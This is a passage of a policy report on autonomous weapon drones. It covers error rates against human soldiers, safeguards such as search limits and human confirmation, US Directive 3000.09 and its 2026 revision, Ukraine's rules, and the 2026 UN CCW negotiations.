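A third group would judge machines against the people they replace. All soldiers make mistakes, and Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. If software made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same circumstances, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths, and commanders might have a duty to use it. Shoker and Dorsey note that better technology can raise the legal standard, because precautions that used to be impossible become feasible.

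There is very little evidence that small drones recognise targets as reliably as people do. In Pentagon figures reported in 2024, human analysts identified objects correctly much more often than Project Maven's software did, though the software has probably improved since. A proper comparison would need many trials. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that software with a 1% error rate beats people with a 2% rate, testers would need to show about 2,300 vehicles to each.

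As with lock-on, more strikes can mean more wrong strikes, even at a lower error rate. If cheap drones made half as many mistakes per strike as soldiers but carried out ten times as many strikes, wrong strikes would rise fivefold. Whether the drones were better would then depend on what the extra strikes achieved and on whether the army would otherwise have used artillery.

According to the ICRC, the duty to take precautions may require a commander to choose another weapon if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike. One such alternative is a piloted drone with software that marks targets for the pilot. Where that is feasible, an autonomous drone would have to do better than the pilot and software together. Jamming can make piloting infeasible, but a commander could sometimes wait or control the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

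### What safeguards can achieve

Limiting the search area and time reduces false alarms roughly in proportion to the drop in the number of civilian vehicles the drone meets. Over a road with 60 civilian vehicles an hour and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a half-hour search would produce 0.15 wrong designations on average, or about one in every seven flights. A five-minute search would produce one in every 40 flights. The shorter search would also find fewer targets, so the reduction in wrong designations per target hit would be smaller. The commander's information would also have less time to go out of date.

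Target limits need precise wording. The US directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a swarm launched at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the directive allows the drones to search for them one by one. False alarms are most likely in such a search, because the drones have to examine anything in the area that might be a tank instead of a column in a known place.

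Human confirmation can greatly reduce the share of wrong strikes. In the example with 9 correct and 9.5 wrong designations, if a person approves 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the share of wrong strikes falls from 51% to 10%. If the person is hurried and approves 60% of the wrong ones, it falls only to 40%.

Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credited AI systems with producing about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, a single team working round the clock would have about 86 seconds for each. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, University of Edinburgh professor Andrew Hoskins says the human check is an illusion because operators nearly always face pressure to defer to the machine. His claim is fair for someone working through a long list of targets, but too strong for a pilot who chooses a target and then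 locks on.

The person checking the target may also make the same mistake as the software, since both see the same blurred picture. A check helps most when it uses other information, such as a second camera, a map of aid convoys or a radio call to troops nearby. On a jammed front, the person has to confirm the target before the link fails, which in practice means at lock-on. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that someone has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous.

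When the link fails, a drone could instead leave doubtful objects alone, but legal doubt is hard to turn into a number. Suppose that, in a test with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, 95 of every 100 vehicles that receive a certain score are military. Over a road where civilian vehicles are 19 times as common as military ones, the same score would go to 95 civilian vehicles for every 95 military ones, so the chance that a vehicle with that score is military would fall from 95% to 50%. To decide when to abstain, a drone therefore needs both well-calibrated scores and an estimate of how common targets are where it is flying.

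The ICRC wants drones that nobody can monitor to be able to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that switches them off. It adds that these features alone don't fulfil the duty to take precautions. They would limit how long a faulty drone stays dangerous, but would not stop it from selecting the wrong vehicle before they take effect.

### Policy in the United States and Ukraine

The United States permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful, but does not specify a permitted error rate. Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.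 Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the department has never said directly that it isn't using any.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline. One of the memorandum's aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing.

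Cutting paperwork could shorten a test harmlessly, but running fewer trials would weaken the evidence that the error rate is low. Reducing the number of error-free trials from 3,000 to 300 would raise the lowest error rate that the test could rule out from 0.1% to 1%.

The department has also decided to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. With fewer limits in contracts, more depends on what the law allows and how well the department tests for compliance. Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use more autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

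Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. But UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. As written, the rule is stricter than the American one, and it is harder to apply under jamming. Russia's use of autonomous drones adds to the pressure to relax it. Despite his doubts about human checks, Hoskins says a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can.

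### The UN talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. In July 2026 the expert group produced a draft that would have prohibited using these weapons when their effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC welcomed the draft as a basis for a treaty but objected that it didn't ban weapons aimed at people and that it dropped an earlier limit to objects that are military by nature.

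The draft would have required the functions that identify and select targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", but it gave no figure for "adequately". A single number would be hard to justify, since a false-alarm rate that is tolerable over an empty sea would be disastrous over a town. Negotiators could instead require states to report an error rate for each intended use and show the tests used to measure it.

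Some governments would not accept even the draft's general wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the group adopted a heavily weakened version in September. By the midpoint of the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. One proposal would have had states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

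The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal force open. Any member, including Russia and the United States, can block the next step. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines, but it would bind only the states that joined.
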